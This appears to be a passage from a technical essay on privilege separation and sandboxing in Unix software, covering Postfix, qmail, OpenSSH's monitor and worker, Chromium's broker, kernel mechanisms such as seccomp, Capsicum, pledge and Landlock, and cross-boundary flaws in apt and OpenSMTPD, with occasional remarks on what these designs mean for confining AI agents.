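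Venema put two options to the Bugtraq security mailing list. Postfix could keep the open directory and try to make its file names secret, or it could protect the directory and give a small program the right to write there. Perry Metzger argued for the small program, which he thought would need about twenty lines of code. Venema agreed the same day, adding, "It feels like a defeat, using a set-gid program".

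The program, postdrop, creates a file in maildrop and copies its standard input into it, according to Postfix's *postdrop* manual. It has the set-group-ID bit, so it runs with the caller's UID plus membership of a group whose special right is to write in maildrop. Venema told the list that postdrop needed this right only to create the queue file, and to delete it if a signal interrupted the process. Users normally start postdrop indirectly, by running a command that imitates Sendmail's.

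Another daemon, pickup, later collects the file, checks that it is well formed even though postdrop wrote it, and hands it to cleanup. A user who exploits a flaw in postdrop to run code can interfere with mail waiting in maildrop, but gets neither root nor the postfix account, and so cannot reach the main queue. The same flaw in the old Sendmail binary would have given the user root.

Postdrop is a good example of a least-privilege helper, a small program that has one right and performs one operation with it. Like ssh-keysign, it takes data from the caller but does not let the caller choose the operation. It needs less trust than ssh-keysign because it never has root. Venema could make it this narrow because he knew which directory local mail had to reach, whereas nobody knows in advance what access a tool will need when an agent has yet to write it.

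### Giving up root after login

Two servers from the same period apply similar ideas to sessions in which a user logs in. vsftpd, a file-transfer server, parses network data in an unprivileged process and sends privileged requests to a small parent process, which treats them all as untrusted. Unusually, the parent calculates after login which privileges the session will still need. With some settings the session needs none, so the parent exits and no part of the server has any privilege left.

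popa3d's *DESIGN* describes a server from which users download their mail. It handles the login in two short-lived child processes, one to read the name and password and one to check them, and both exit as soon as they have reported a result. The parent then drops root completely and continues as the user who logged in. Extra processes sound costly, but on one machine popa3d used 32 minutes of processor time for 12,749 sessions, while the server it replaced had used about 36 minutes for 12,025. More than half of popa3d's time went to the temporary children, on a system with deliberately slow password hashing.

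### Bernstein's case against least privilege

By 2007 Bernstein no longer believed that qmail's separate accounts had done any good, and he wrote that minimizing privilege "didn't help at all". In 1997 he had offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. Nobody had claimed the money ten years later, and he raised the offer to $1,000. He credited this record to qmail having few bugs. He knew of four in the 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole.

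Bernstein argued that if programmers make one bug in every N words of code, a computer with 10,000N words of code has about 10,000 bugs, and presumably many of those are security holes. Programmers can reduce the number of holes by making fewer bugs per word, writing less code to do the same job, or reducing the amount of trusted code, which he defined as all code whose bugs could violate the user's security requirements. He called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" because it does none of these things. It may reduce the damage from some holes, but it almost never fixes them.

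Bernstein's example is the helper program that Netscape, an early web browser, used to look up network addresses. Researchers had confined the helper so that it could not read or write the local disk. When a bug turned up in the lookup code, an attacker could still take over the helper, give the browser false addresses and steal the user's web connections, because none of this required disk access. The confinement therefore did not remove the need to fix the bug.

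Bernstein judged qmail by the same standard. An attacker who took over qmail-remote would get only the unprivileged qmailr account, but could still use it to steal and corrupt all outgoing mail, which Bernstein called "a security disaster". He regretted drawing attention to the small amount of code that could affect root's files, when nearly all of qmail could affect the files or mail of ordinary users. The same complaint could apply to the Postfix table, since smtpd can reach everyone's queued mail without root.

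Bernstein did recommend confining some programs. He suggested putting a program that decompresses JPEG images into an "extreme sandbox", where it could read one image, write one bitmap, use a limited amount of memory and do nothing else. An attacker who took it over could produce any bitmap, but could have done that anyway by sending a different picture, so the program's bugs would no longer matter for security. The same approach would have worked for Sendmail's address extraction, if the code could read only one message and print only one address.

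Bernstein and Venema disagree partly about what counts as success. Venema considers it a gain if an attacker gets the postfix account instead of root. Bernstein counts confinement as a success only if the attacker can then do nothing the user would object to. That is a better test of a finished design, but he recognized that it is hard to pass when a program combines data from several sources. If a mail reader handles many messages in one process, the kernel does nothing to stop one message from corrupting another. He suggested processing each source separately and merging the results as late as possible.

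An agent that reads several people's emails into one context has the same problem. Bernstein's first two remedies, fewer bugs and less code, are also hard to apply to an agent that makes its own tools, because they depend on controlling how people write software, and the agent keeps adding more code.

### Evidence from the mail servers' flaws

Sendmail's advisories support both views. Thirteen advisories in fifteen years are evidence that Sendmail had too many bugs, as Bernstein says. Ten of them were for bugs that gave the attacker the entire machine because the buggy code ran as root, which is the problem Venema's design addresses.

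Postfix had a comparable flaw in smtpd, its most exposed program. Venema (2011), in *Memory corruption in Postfix SMTP server Cyrus SASL support (CVE-2011-1720)*, reports a memory error that had gone unnoticed since March 2000 and affected servers that used certain login methods. The known effect was a crash, but Venema could not rule out that an attacker might run code remotely. Such code would have run as the postfix user, without control over processes under other accounts. This is good evidence that the split changes the consequences of a bug, although no exploitation was reported, so the containment was never tested. Bernstein could fairly reply that the mail in the queue would still have been exposed.

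In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported three flaws in how qmail handled very large sizes. Bernstein replied that they were not a problem because nobody gives gigabytes of memory to the process that receives mail. In 2007 he described a flaw of this kind as the closest qmail had come to a security hole. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) showed that the flaws also affected qmail-local, and that none of the packages its researchers examined limited that program's memory. They built a working remote attack on the default configuration of the qmail package for Debian, a Linux distribution. The attack let them run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts.

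This weakens Bernstein's explanation of qmail's record. At least one of its few bugs was a serious hole, and it had been there all along. A memory limit, about 7 megabytes on Debian, protected the network-facing process. The startup script set this limit from outside the program. Bernstein replied that he had documented the assumption for years, ran every qmail service under such a limit and recommended that others do the same. Although the limit restricted the process's memory rather than its privileges, it made the bug unexploitable without fixing it.

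The separate accounts helped less. They kept the attacker from getting root access, as promised in qmail's documentation, but left nearly all the users' accounts open to the attacker. Bernstein had guaranteed that nobody could use qmail to steal or corrupt other users' data. The design failed by that standard, much as he had said it would if a serious bug ever turned up.

Bernstein's comparison with Sendmail also cannot establish that privilege separation was useless. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, complained that Bernstein attacked only Sendmail and left out Postfix, Exim and Courier. Postfix is the most important omission because its author expected bugs and planned for them. qmail also differed from Sendmail in several ways. Version 1.03 had about 125,000 words of code, roughly half as many as the Sendmail of the same year, and its author was unusually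 careful, so its record can't show how much the separate accounts contributed. A fairer test is to check which of a single program's known bugs a split would have contained, as Provos and colleagues did with OpenSSH.

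## OpenSSH's privileged monitor and unprivileged worker

A Postfix daemon can finish its work on a message by handing it to the next daemon, but a login server may have to serve the same user for hours. It can need root at any time during the session, including at the end to clean up the terminal. If it dropped root after login, as popa3d does, those later jobs would fail. Provos and colleagues' redesign therefore keeps a root process running for the whole session, but only the worker reads from the network.

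### Why a sandbox was not enough

Tools that restrict a program from outside already existed in 2003. Provos had written one, Systrace, which checks system calls against a policy. Provos and colleagues argued that such a tool could not confine a login server well. The server has to start a shell for any user who supplies the right password, and the only record of a successful login is in the server's own memory. If a process requests a switch to user 1000, the sandbox cannot check whether user 1000 has logged in. Its policy must therefore always allow the request, so an attacker who takes over the server without logging in can do whatever any logged-in user could.

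Splitting OpenSSH puts the decision to accept a login in the monitor, which an attacker who has taken over the worker does not control. According to the project's web page, *Privilege Separated OpenSSH* (Center for Information Technology Integration, 2002), a corrupted worker may treat a stranger as logged in, but the stranger gets no access unless the monitor has also accepted the login.

### Starting the worker

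The daemon that listens on port 22 still forks a child for each connection. In the new design, this child is the monitor, which keeps root privileges and creates the worker.

1. The monitor calls socketpair, which creates two connected sockets for passing messages between processes.
2. It forks. The new process, the worker, inherits the network connection and one end of the socket pair.
3. The worker, which is still root, uses chroot to make an empty directory the root of its file system. It has to do this before dropping root, because only root may call chroot.
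4. It changes its user and group IDs to ones that nothing else uses.
5. It begins reading data from the network.

OpenSSH's *README.privsep* (2002), its installation notes, names the worker's directory /var/empty and its account sshd, and warns administrators not to let other daemons use the account. A worker running under a shared account such as nobody could interfere with any other program running under the same account.

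The workers all run under the sshd account until their users log in. This raises fanf's objection to Postfix, that one process might use the debugging interface to attack another with the same UID. Provos and colleagues relied on the kernel to prevent this. When a process changes from root to another UID, the kernel marks it, and only root may then debug it or send it signals.

Because fork copies the parent's memory, the programmers also had to keep secrets out of the worker's copy. As late as December 2016, OpenSSH's *release 7.4* fixed a theoretical leak of private-key material into the worker's memory, although nobody had observed such a leak with normal-sized keys.

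### What the worker can ask for

A request from the worker starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit number for the type of request, followed by arguments in a format fixed for that type. For version 2 of the protocol, excluding the optional login methods, the monitor's source code (Provos and Friedl 2002, *monitor.c*) lists eight types of request before login and five after. Provos and colleagues classify requests by what the worker is supposed to get back.

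Most of the worker's requests to the monitor are informational, meaning the monitor returns a fact or the result of a calculation. For example, when a user logs in by answering a challenge, the worker requests the challenge from the monitor, shows it to the user and sends back the response. The monitor then checks the response against the challenge it stored. *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*, a set of MIT lecture notes, raises the question of why the worker could not produce the challenge itself. The check depends on the challenge being fresh, and a captured worker could reuse an old one whose answer the attacker already knew.

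A capability request returns an open file descriptor. The worker cannot open a pseudo-terminal, for example, because the device belongs to root. The monitor opens it, makes the logged-in user its owner and sends the descriptor over the socket in a control message. The kernel then adds a matching entry to the worker's table of open files, and the worker can use the terminal as if it had opened the device itself.

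The monitor avoids the problem Hardy's compiler had by taking no file name from the worker. It chooses the terminal itself and gets the owner from its own record of who logged in, so a captured worker cannot make it open some other file.

A change-of-identity request gives the worker the UID of the user who has just logged in. This was the hardest kind of request to implement, because the worker lacks the privilege to change its own UID and most Unix systems don't let even root change another process's UID. The monitor therefore waits for the old worker to exit and forks a new one, which switches to the user's UID. The new worker must continue the same encrypted connection, so the old worker sends the monitor its encryption keys, packet counters, buffered network data and compression state before exiting.

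Provos and colleagues admit that exporting state is "messy", and the compression state was the worst part. The zlib library compresses the connection as one continuous stream, and its data structures contain pointers that would be wrong if the structures moved to a different memory address. Provos and colleagues therefore made zlib allocate its memory from a region that the monitor and worker shared, so the data stayed at the same addresses when the worker exited.

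OpenSSH's developers considered a simpler-looking design with a monitor and two workers, in which the original worker keeps handling encryption and a second one runs the user's shell. This design needs no state export or shared memory, but every byte must pass through an extra process. They also thought it added little security, since a logged-in user can already run any command under that account, though they conceded that it might help on servers that restrict which commands a user may run.

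### One password login

The monitor has a table of request types, each with a flag that shows whether the worker may use it now. Provos and colleagues describe this as a finite-state machine, a model in which the current state determines which inputs are valid. The table below follows one password login in the 2002 code. At the start, the monitor allows only the first two requests listed.

| Request | What the monitor does | What the worker receives | What becomes available |
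|---|---|---|---|
| Key-exchange numbers | Checks the requested sizes and reads a file of suitable numbers | Numbers for the key exchange | Nothing new |
| Signature | Signs a hash of the key exchange with the server's private key | The signature | User lookup |
| User lookup | Checks that the account exists and may log in | The account's details, with an asterisk in place of the password hash | Choice of service |
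| Choice of service | Records the service and login method | No reply | Password and other login requests |
| Password check | Compares the password with the stored hash | Yes or no | After a yes, the requests for a logged-in session |

The worker can make each of the first four requests only once before login. It can repeat the password check, so a user who mistypes a password can try again. If the worker sends a request that is unknown or not allowed at that moment, the monitor terminates and the connection ends. An uncompromised worker never sends such a request, so this rule does not interrupt legitimate connections.

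The monitor also repeats checks that the worker should already have made. For example, it tests the key-exchange sizes again "in case the child got corrupted", according to a comment in the code. For a public-key login, the monitor remembers which key it approved, then checks that the user's signature covers this connection and the user name from the earlier lookup. A captured worker therefore can't get one user's key approved and present it for another user. Only certain request types may complete a login, and the monitor exits if any other type returns success.

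After a successful password check, the monitor applies its own rule on whether root may log in by this method. It then collects the old worker's state, starts the new worker and switches to a second table of permitted requests. This table lets the worker request key-exchange numbers and signatures as often as it needs, because the two sides may renew their keys repeatedly. The worker can also ask the monitor to open and close terminals and end the session, but it can no longer ask it to look up users or check passwords.

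An attacker who captures the worker can still learn a few things from valid requests. The lookup reply reveals whether an account exists, though for only one name per connection. The 2002 monitor counts failed passwords but sets no limit, so the attacker could keep guessing that account's password. As MIT notes, an attacker could mostly do this anyway by trying to log in normally.

### Signing without handing over the key

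The server's private key proves to clients that they have reached the right machine. If the monitor gave the key to the worker, an attacker who took over one worker could copy the key and impersonate the server as long as the key remained in use, even after the administrator had fixed the bug. The monitor therefore returns only signatures. It accepts exactly 20 bytes to sign, the length of the hash that the key exchange produces.

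This protects the key from theft but not from misuse. In *Structuring Protocol Implementations to Protect Sensitive Data*, Marchenko and Karp agree that the split keeps attackers from getting root, but point out that a captured worker can request a signature on data of the attacker's choice, which they call an oracle attack. The monitor can check the length of the hash but cannot tell which key exchange it came from. An attacker who also controls the network between a user and the server can use such a signature to pose as the server to that user. MIT calls this "Slightly worrisome" but notes that the signature is useless for future connections, because each one needs a signature on new random data.

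Marchenko and Karp's other attack seems more serious. The worker calculates the session key, which encrypts everything the user sends. An attacker who relays a real user's connection through a compromised worker can read that key, decrypt the user's password and insert commands that run with the user's rights. As a remedy, Marchenko and Karp divided the program further, into separate stages for agreeing on the session key, authenticating the user and running the session.

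Bernstein had made the same complaint about qmail, that protecting root does not protect the users. Provos and colleagues set out to prevent unauthorized privileges, and their design does that. To protect the users' data as well, a designer has to consider what an attacker could do with every value the worker can read and every result it can request.

### Small changes to the code

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines, or 2 percent, and added about 3,000 lines for the monitor and for packing data into messages. Many of the changes were a single line, such as wrapping the call to the function that checks a password. With separation switched on, the wrapped call sends a request to the monitor and waits for the answer, so the surrounding code can stay as it was. According to the project's web page, separation before login was complete on March 11, 2002, and a week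 later the finished version entered the source code of OpenBSD, the operating system whose developers maintain OpenSSH.

The redesign hardly affected speed. On a 1.13 GHz laptop, an uncompressed login took 0.767 seconds with the old version and 0.774 seconds with the new one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Copying a 10-megabyte file took 1.989 seconds with the old version and 1.994 with the new one. The worker and monitor exchange short messages, mostly at login, while most of the data goes straight through the worker.

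Provos and colleagues also counted the lines that run on each side of the split, including the parts of outside libraries that OpenSSH uses.

| Code | Unprivileged lines | Privileged lines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH itself | 10,360 | 3,403 |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 3,138 | 4,109 |
| zlib (compression library) | 4,091 | 0 |
| S/Key (one-time passwords) | 0 | 879 |
| Total | 17,589 (67.7%) | 8,391 (32.3%) |

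Only 900 of the privileged lines are the monitor's own code. Almost half belong to OpenSSL, which the monitor needs for signatures. The trusted computing base is therefore much bigger than the monitor's own code, and it also includes the kernel.

### Do two thirds of the bugs become harmless?

From these counts, Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of newly found or introduced bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. They called it a "back of the envelope analysis" and said they were assuming that programming errors are spread fairly evenly through the code.

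That assumption is doubtful. The worst flaw of 2002 was in the code for challenge-response logins, which made up about 500 of 27,000 lines (Friedl, 2002, *Revised OpenSSH Security Advisory*). According to Friedl, the developers had largely rewritten this code between versions 2.9 and 2.9.9, and 2.9.9 is the first version with the flaw. If bugs are more common in recently written code, the 3,000 lines added for the split are more likely to contain them than 3,000 older lines.

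An attacker can exploit a bug only if the attacker's data can reach it, so MIT compares the two sides by attack surface as well as by size. The worker parses arbitrary data from the network, while the monitor accepts a few requests with a fixed structure. By this measure, the split should contain more than two thirds of the exploitable bugs. But the privileged third also includes the code that decides whether a login succeeds. A mistake there can let an unauthorized user in without any memory error, and the split does not prevent this.

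All five past flaws that Provos and colleagues discuss were in code that now runs in the worker, which fits the more hopeful view. But five is a small sample. If each flaw had an independent two-thirds chance of being on the unprivileged side, all five would be there about 13 percent of the time. Marchenko and Karp also showed that containing a bug in the worker means only that it does not lead to root.

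### The flaws the split would have contained

Each of the five flaws could give an attacker root on a server without privilege separation. With privilege separation, the attacker's access depends on whether the faulty code runs before or after login.

| Flaw | When an attacker can reach it | What the attacker gets with the split |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code meant to detect an attack on version 1 of the protocol | Before login | The sshd account, in an empty directory |
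| Memory error in zlib | Before login | The same |
| Errors in challenge-response logins | Before login | The same |
| Off-by-one error in the code for channels, which carry separate streams over one connection | After login | The user's own account |
| Error in passing on Kerberos tickets, a kind of login credential | After login | The user's own account |

The split matters more for the three flaws that an attacker can reach before login, because without it they would let someone with no account take over the machine. The other two require an account, and with the split the attacker gains nothing beyond it. These two show why the worker must stay unprivileged for the whole session, since a design that separated privileges only until login would have stopped only the first three.

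An audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found the zlib error in the table, because the error was in somebody else's library. CERT Coordination Center's *OpenSSH contains a one-off overflow of an array in the channel handling* (2002) explains that a malicious server could also use the channel error against a client that connected to it, and splitting the server does not protect the client.

The challenge-response flaw is the best evidence of the five, because Provos and colleagues did not know about it when they designed the split. It also caused the first emergency in which anyone needed the split. In June 2002, before releasing a fix, OpenSSH's developers told users to upgrade and turn on privilege separation, which let the developers protect users without describing the bug. Friedl explains that telling people simply to disable challenge-response logins would have shown attackers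 where to look.

Some vendors were unhappy. Friedl estimated that the separation code was only about 90 percent functional in that release. Users had to turn off compression on old Linux kernels, and the code did not work fully with PAM, which many Unix machines use to support different login methods. Sun said its own patch would leave out privilege separation because it was not yet stable on Solaris.

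CERT Coordination Center's *OpenSSH vulnerabilities in challenge response handling* (2002) gave a more cautious assessment than the developers did. It recommended the split to reduce the impact of the flaws but warned that attackers could still exploit them and cause a denial of service. None of these accounts describes an attacker who took over a worker but got no further, so the claim that the split would have contained the five flaws comes from analyzing the code.

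### What the split leaves open

Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker who captures the worker can make any system call from it. An error in the kernel could then give the attacker control of the whole machine, whatever the worker's UID. They acknowledge such errors in a footnote, citing one in OpenBSD's select call that let an attacker run code inside the kernel.

An empty root directory and an unused UID also do not stop the worker from opening network connections. It can contact other machines from the server's address, which some of them may trust. Provos and colleagues suggested blocking these connections with an outside tool such as Systrace. The restriction would not depend on who was logging in, since a worker has no reason to open such connections before login. They also suggested a sandbox to hide system information, such as the process IDs of other programs, that might help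 the attacker break into another service.

A captured worker can also use up the machine's memory or processor time, or create processes until nothing else can run. Limits on the number of processes and open files would reduce this, and the monitor could kill a worker that used too much processor time. Provos and colleagues treated denial of service as outside the scope of their paper.

The monitor's own interface also needed careful auditing because an attacker could send it malformed requests. Red Hat's *CVE-2006-5794* describes a weakness in how the monitor verified that a login had succeeded. To exploit it, an attacker would first have needed another flaw to capture the worker, and nobody knew of one. CIRCL, a Luxembourg center that tracks security flaws, lists two more monitor flaws from 2015, both in the requests added for PAM. In one, the monitor accepted a user name that it should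 have ignored. In the other, an attacker who controlled the sshd account could gain privileges by sending a request unexpectedly early, which the state machine was supposed to prevent.

In 2016 OpenSSH's developers reported that some compilers could remove a safety check from the code that managed zlib's shared memory, which might have let a captured worker attack the monitor. The worker could reach this code even when compression before login was off, as it had been by default for more than ten years. The developers removed compression before login from the server and made the monitor stricter about the order of login requests. In July 2026, OpenSSH again tightened the checks on connection state passed between the separated processes (OpenSSH, 2026).

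These flaws are less severe than the ones the split confines to the worker, since most of them require an attacker to break into the worker first. But they show that the boundary between worker and monitor needs as much maintenance as the rest of the program. The state transfer was the most complicated part of the original design, and it still needed repairs more than twenty years later.

### Why the method suited OpenSSH

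OpenSSH has kept this basic design. Privilege separation had been the default for almost 15 years when *release 7.5* made it mandatory, and the process tree in Damien Miller's *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (2024) still had a monitor with one worker before login and another after it.

Privilege separation worked so well in OpenSSH partly because a login server needs root for very few things. MIT describes OpenSSH as an unusually easy case because its connections are largely independent and the monitor guards only a few resources, such as the private key and the password database. By contrast, a web application may use many databases and services, with permissions that change while it runs.

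The programmers could also list the privileged operations in advance, but they had to keep updating the list. Each login method that needed privileges, such as PAM or Kerberos, required new table entries and new monitor code to handle them. Somebody had to write and audit that code before users could have the feature, and the 2015 flaws were in entries of this kind. An agent that writes a new tool mid-task cannot wait for this work, so the tool would have to use requests that the monitor already handles.

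Finally, the programmers could express each operation as a short request with a fixed meaning. The monitor can check a user name, a 20-byte hash or a request for a terminal without inferring why the worker sent it. If the table had included a request to run any command as root, an attacker who took control of the worker would have had root access, despite the worker's separate UID and empty directory.

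## Kernel sandboxes and the flaws that crossed the boundary

OpenSSH's developers split their server by hand, and most of the monitor code they wrote could not be used in other programs. Over the next two decades, other developers made privilege separation easier. Some wrote tools that did part of the splitting, while others changed operating system kernels so that a program could restrict itself without root privileges.

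### Tools for splitting programs

*Privman* (Kilpatrick, 2003) presents a library for splitting Unix daemons. The program starts as root and calls priv_init, which forks. The parent becomes the monitor, and the child continues as an unprivileged worker. The programmer replaces each call that needs root with the library's version, such as priv_open. The monitor opens the file and passes the worker a descriptor, as OpenSSH's monitor does for terminals.

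A configuration file sets each program's limits. One of Kilpatrick's examples allows a small network service only to attach to port 7, append to one log file and fork. The worker can't regain root, but it can request anything the configuration allows at any time. Kilpatrick acknowledged that OpenSSH's monitor is stricter, because its developers knew that some requests should happen only once.

Adapting programs took little work. Kilpatrick changed 26 of about 2,800 lines in the web server thttpd and 75 of about 32,000 in the file-transfer server wu-ftpd. In a load test, the split wu-ftpd supported an average of 217 users at once, compared with 229 for the original, though the original's results varied by about 20 users between runs.

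Programmers can add their own operations to Privman's monitor, but only before the split. Kilpatrick explains that allowing additions later would essentially let the worker run any code as root. This restriction is awkward for an agent that makes its own tools, because it may need a new privileged operation after it has started reading text from strangers.

*Privtrans* (Brumley and Song, 2004) automated more of the work. The programmer marks a few variables or functions in the source code as privileged. Privtrans traces where the marked data can go and rewrites the affected calls so that the monitor makes them. OpenSSH needed only two marks, one for the private keys and one for the login mechanism. Privtrans changed 42 calls and produced a split similar to the manual one. If the programmer misses a privileged operation, the worker attempts it without the necessary rights and fails, so testing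 can reveal the mistake.

Brumley and Song criticized Privman because its monitor controls who gets access to a resource but cannot control how a worker uses a descriptor once it has one. Privtrans keeps the descriptor or key in the monitor and gives the worker a random number that refers to it, so the monitor can check every use. The extra messages made ping, a program that tests network connections, 46 percent slower, but thttpd only 6 percent slower.

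The programmer writes Privtrans's policy in C, as part of the monitor. Brumley and Song also describe how to derive a basic policy from the source code. This policy allows privileged calls only in an order the original program could have produced, but if a call was inside a loop, a compromised worker can repeat it forever. No such policy exists for a tool that an agent has not yet written.

### Chromium's renderer and broker

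A web browser parses data and runs scripts from strangers. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Google split Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, into a worker and a monitor. The worker, called the rendering engine, parses pages, decodes images and runs scripts inside a sandbox. The monitor handles files, windows and the network.

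The monitor avoids parsing where it can. To show a website's icon, it downloads the image and sends it to a rendering engine to decode. The engine returns a plain bitmap, which the monitor copies to the screen. Bernstein had proposed much the same arrangement for JPEG images a year earlier.

If a compromised renderer could name any file for upload, it could send the user's documents to an attacker. The monitor therefore displays the file picker itself, and the user's choice gives that renderer permission to upload that one file. The user does not have to write a policy beforehand.

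Chromium's *Sandbox* documentation, which covers the current Windows version, calls the monitor the broker. The broker sets a renderer's rules before starting it, and nobody can change them while it runs. The renderer starts with nearly all the user's rights, because Windows needs them to load the program, and then gives them up with a call it cannot undo. If the renderer leaves open a sensitive handle (the Windows counterpart of a file descriptor), an attacker can use the handle to escape. The key files that ssh-keysign left open caused the same kind of problem.

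To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues examined a year of patched flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70 percent) would have been in Chromium's sandboxed renderer and 11 in the monitor. The researchers could not classify the other five. The 70 percent is close to the two thirds that Provos and colleagues estimated for OpenSSH, but it comes from actual flaws rather than a count of lines of code.

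Eight of those 11 flaws came from passing badly checked input to system calls. Barth and colleagues concluded that sandboxing more of the browser would not have helped with these, because some part of the browser must eventually make the calls. The monitor had about 700,000 lines of code, far more than OpenSSH's, while the renderer had a million.

The 2008 design protected the user's files but not the user's web accounts. An attacker who took over a renderer could read the cookies for every website and all the passwords saved in the browser. Plug-ins, which other companies wrote, ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights by default, because existing plug-ins were written to run with those rights.

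### Limits enforced by the kernel

Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, points out that OpenSSH had an advantage over most programs. Its server already ran as root, so it could use chroot and change UIDs to confine its worker. A browser has no root privileges, so early versions of Chromium for Linux included a setuid-root program just to set up the sandbox.

Systrace and similar tools had tried to avoid this, but Anderson calls their approach discredited because it was vulnerable to the same race condition as setuid programs. A process could submit a permitted file name and, after the tool had checked it, change the name in memory or change which file it pointed to. OpenBSD removed Systrace in 2016.

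Linux took another approach in 2005 with seccomp, which originally limited a process to four system calls. The process could read and write files it already had open, return from a signal handler and exit. This was so strict that Chrome's developers needed more than a thousand lines of assembly code to forward other calls to a trusted process. A later version lets a process install a small filter program, which the kernel runs before each system call.

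The filter can read the call's number and arguments, but it can't follow a pointer to a file name in memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this prevents the race that defeated the older tools. It also means a filter can't distinguish one file name from another. Anderson gives the example of a badly designed filter that blocks the open call but allows openat, which can do the same thing. The documentation says that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

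*Capsicum*, published by Watson, Anderson and colleagues in 2010, describes an extension to the FreeBSD operating system that restricts the names a process can use instead of the calls it can make. After a process calls cap_enter, it can no longer reach anything through a global name, such as a file path, process number or network address. It can use only the descriptors it already has or that another process sends it, and each descriptor can have its own list of permitted operations. A process with a descriptor for the directory /lib can open files inside it but cannot use that descriptor to reach /etc.

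Capsicum is close to the remedy that Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler, in a form that Unix programmers can adopt gradually. Confining tcpdump, a network tool with a history of security flaws, took about ten lines of code. Anderson argues that Capsicum is more coherent than its rivals. He helped design it, so he is not a neutral judge, but his openat example shows a real weakness in filtering by system call.

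OpenBSD's developers wanted something easier to use, so they created the pledge system call. A program tells the kernel which of about three dozen groups of operations it will need, and the kernel normally kills it if it tries anything else. Anderson objected that the groups were too broad, since a program that needs to write one private file must keep the right to write every file its user can. A later call, unveil, partly solves this problem by hiding the whole file system except the paths the program names.

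Linux added Landlock in 2021. It lets any process restrict its own access to directories and network ports (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). A process can add more sets of rules but never remove one, and it can open a file only if every set allows it. Older kernels support fewer kinds of restriction, and Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever ones are available. Programs then keep working on older kernels but may be less confined there.

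The table shows who sets each limit and how a process might get around it.

| Mechanism | Who sets the limits | Can the process regain what it gave up? |
|---|---|---|
| Privman | The author of the program's configuration file | No, but the monitor performs anything the file allows |
| Privtrans | The programmer, in the monitor's code | No, but the monitor performs anything the policy allows |
| Chromium on Windows | The broker, before the renderer starts | No, unless a sensitive handle was left open |
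| Capsicum | The program, or a parent that prepares the sandbox | Not by itself, but another process can send it descriptors |
| pledge | The program | No, but a program it starts may be unrestricted |
| unveil | The program | Not once it locks the list, but a program it starts has no such list |
| seccomp and Landlock | The program, or a parent before starting it | No, and its children have the same limits |

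An agent's tools often run as separate programs, so it matters greatly whether new programs start restricted. According to OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* manual page, a process allowed to start other programs can set limits for them in advance; otherwise they start without any. Anderson's 2017 article described an earlier version in which starting a program always cleared the restrictions. New programs still start with no *unveil* restrictions, according to OpenBSD's *unveil* page.

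OpenBSD intends unveil for programs whose developers have carefully designed its use, and warns that hiding files from arbitrary programs is dangerous. Unveil is therefore poorly suited to a tool that an agent has just written. Child processes inherit seccomp and Landlock limits, so these limits apply to the tool regardless of what it contains, and several agent sandboxes use them for this reason.

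### apt and the forged message

Kilpatrick had named the channel between worker and monitor as Privman's largest area of vulnerability, because privileged code reads requests from a process that an attacker may control. In January 2019, the researcher Max Justicz disclosed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2019-3462, in apt, the program that installs software on Debian and Ubuntu.

apt downloads packages in an unprivileged process and installs them from a parent that runs as root. The two communicate in lines of text. When a server redirected a download to another address, the download process decoded the new address and copied it into a message to the parent. The decoded address could contain line breaks, so a malicious server could add lines that the parent read as a second message. An attacker who could alter the network traffic could do the same, since apt normally downloaded packages over unencrypted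 connections.

In the forged message, an attacker could claim that a package had arrived and give its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. The parent compared this hash with the one in Debian's signed list of packages, but trusted the download process to calculate it. The attacker could therefore report the genuine package's hash for a different file, and apt would install that file as root. Users had to download the fix with the vulnerable program, so Debian advised them to turn off redirects while they upgraded.

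The parent assumed that everything on the channel came from its own download process. The attacker did not need to take over that process, which copied the attacker's text into the channel. Including each field's length in the message format would have prevented the forgery, because a line break could not have ended a field early.

A better format would not have fixed the other weakness, because an attacker who took over the download process could still have reported a false hash in a valid message. To contain that attack, the privileged side has to calculate the hash itself, from a copy of the file that the download process can no longer change. OpenSSH's monitor similarly checks passwords itself instead of relying on the unprivileged worker to report whether they are correct.

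### OpenSMTPD and the sender's address

OpenSMTPD, OpenBSD's mail server, also divides its work among processes with different rights. In January 2020, Qualys reported that the sender of a message could still run commands as root. The flaw, CVE-2020-7247, had been exploitable since May 2018.

In OpenSMTPD, an unprivileged process received mail and checked that addresses contained only safe characters. A logic error let it accept unsafe characters if the address had no domain, the part after the @ sign. To deliver mail to a local user's mailbox, OpenSMTPD put the sender's address into a command line and ran it in a shell as root. Shells treat some punctuation as instructions, so part of an address could run as a command.

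By default, the server accepted mail only from its own machine, so an attacker needed a local account. If the administrator had set it to accept mail from the network, anyone who could send it a message could attack it.

The privileged code relied on another process to make the address safe. Repeating the check would have helped, but the larger mistake was building a command from untrusted text. If OpenSMTPD had started the delivery program directly, with the address as a separate argument, no shell would have interpreted the punctuation. In 1987, Bishop had warned about running shells from privileged programs. One of the eight badly checked inputs in Barth and colleagues' survey was also text that a browser had failed to escape before having Windows start another program.

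Text is therefore most dangerous when the privileged side interprets it. OpenSSH's monitor can sign a 20-byte hash without treating any of it as an instruction, whereas a shell parses its input as commands. Kernel restrictions help little here because a mail server's privileged process, for example, must be allowed to start delivery programs. The problem is worse if the privileged side is a language model, since almost any sentence can affect what it does next.

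### OpenSSH and the bug that came back

The third flaw, CVE-2024-6387, was a regression, an old bug that a later change had brought back. Qualys disclosed it on July 1, 2024, and named it regreSSHion. It didn't involve the channel.

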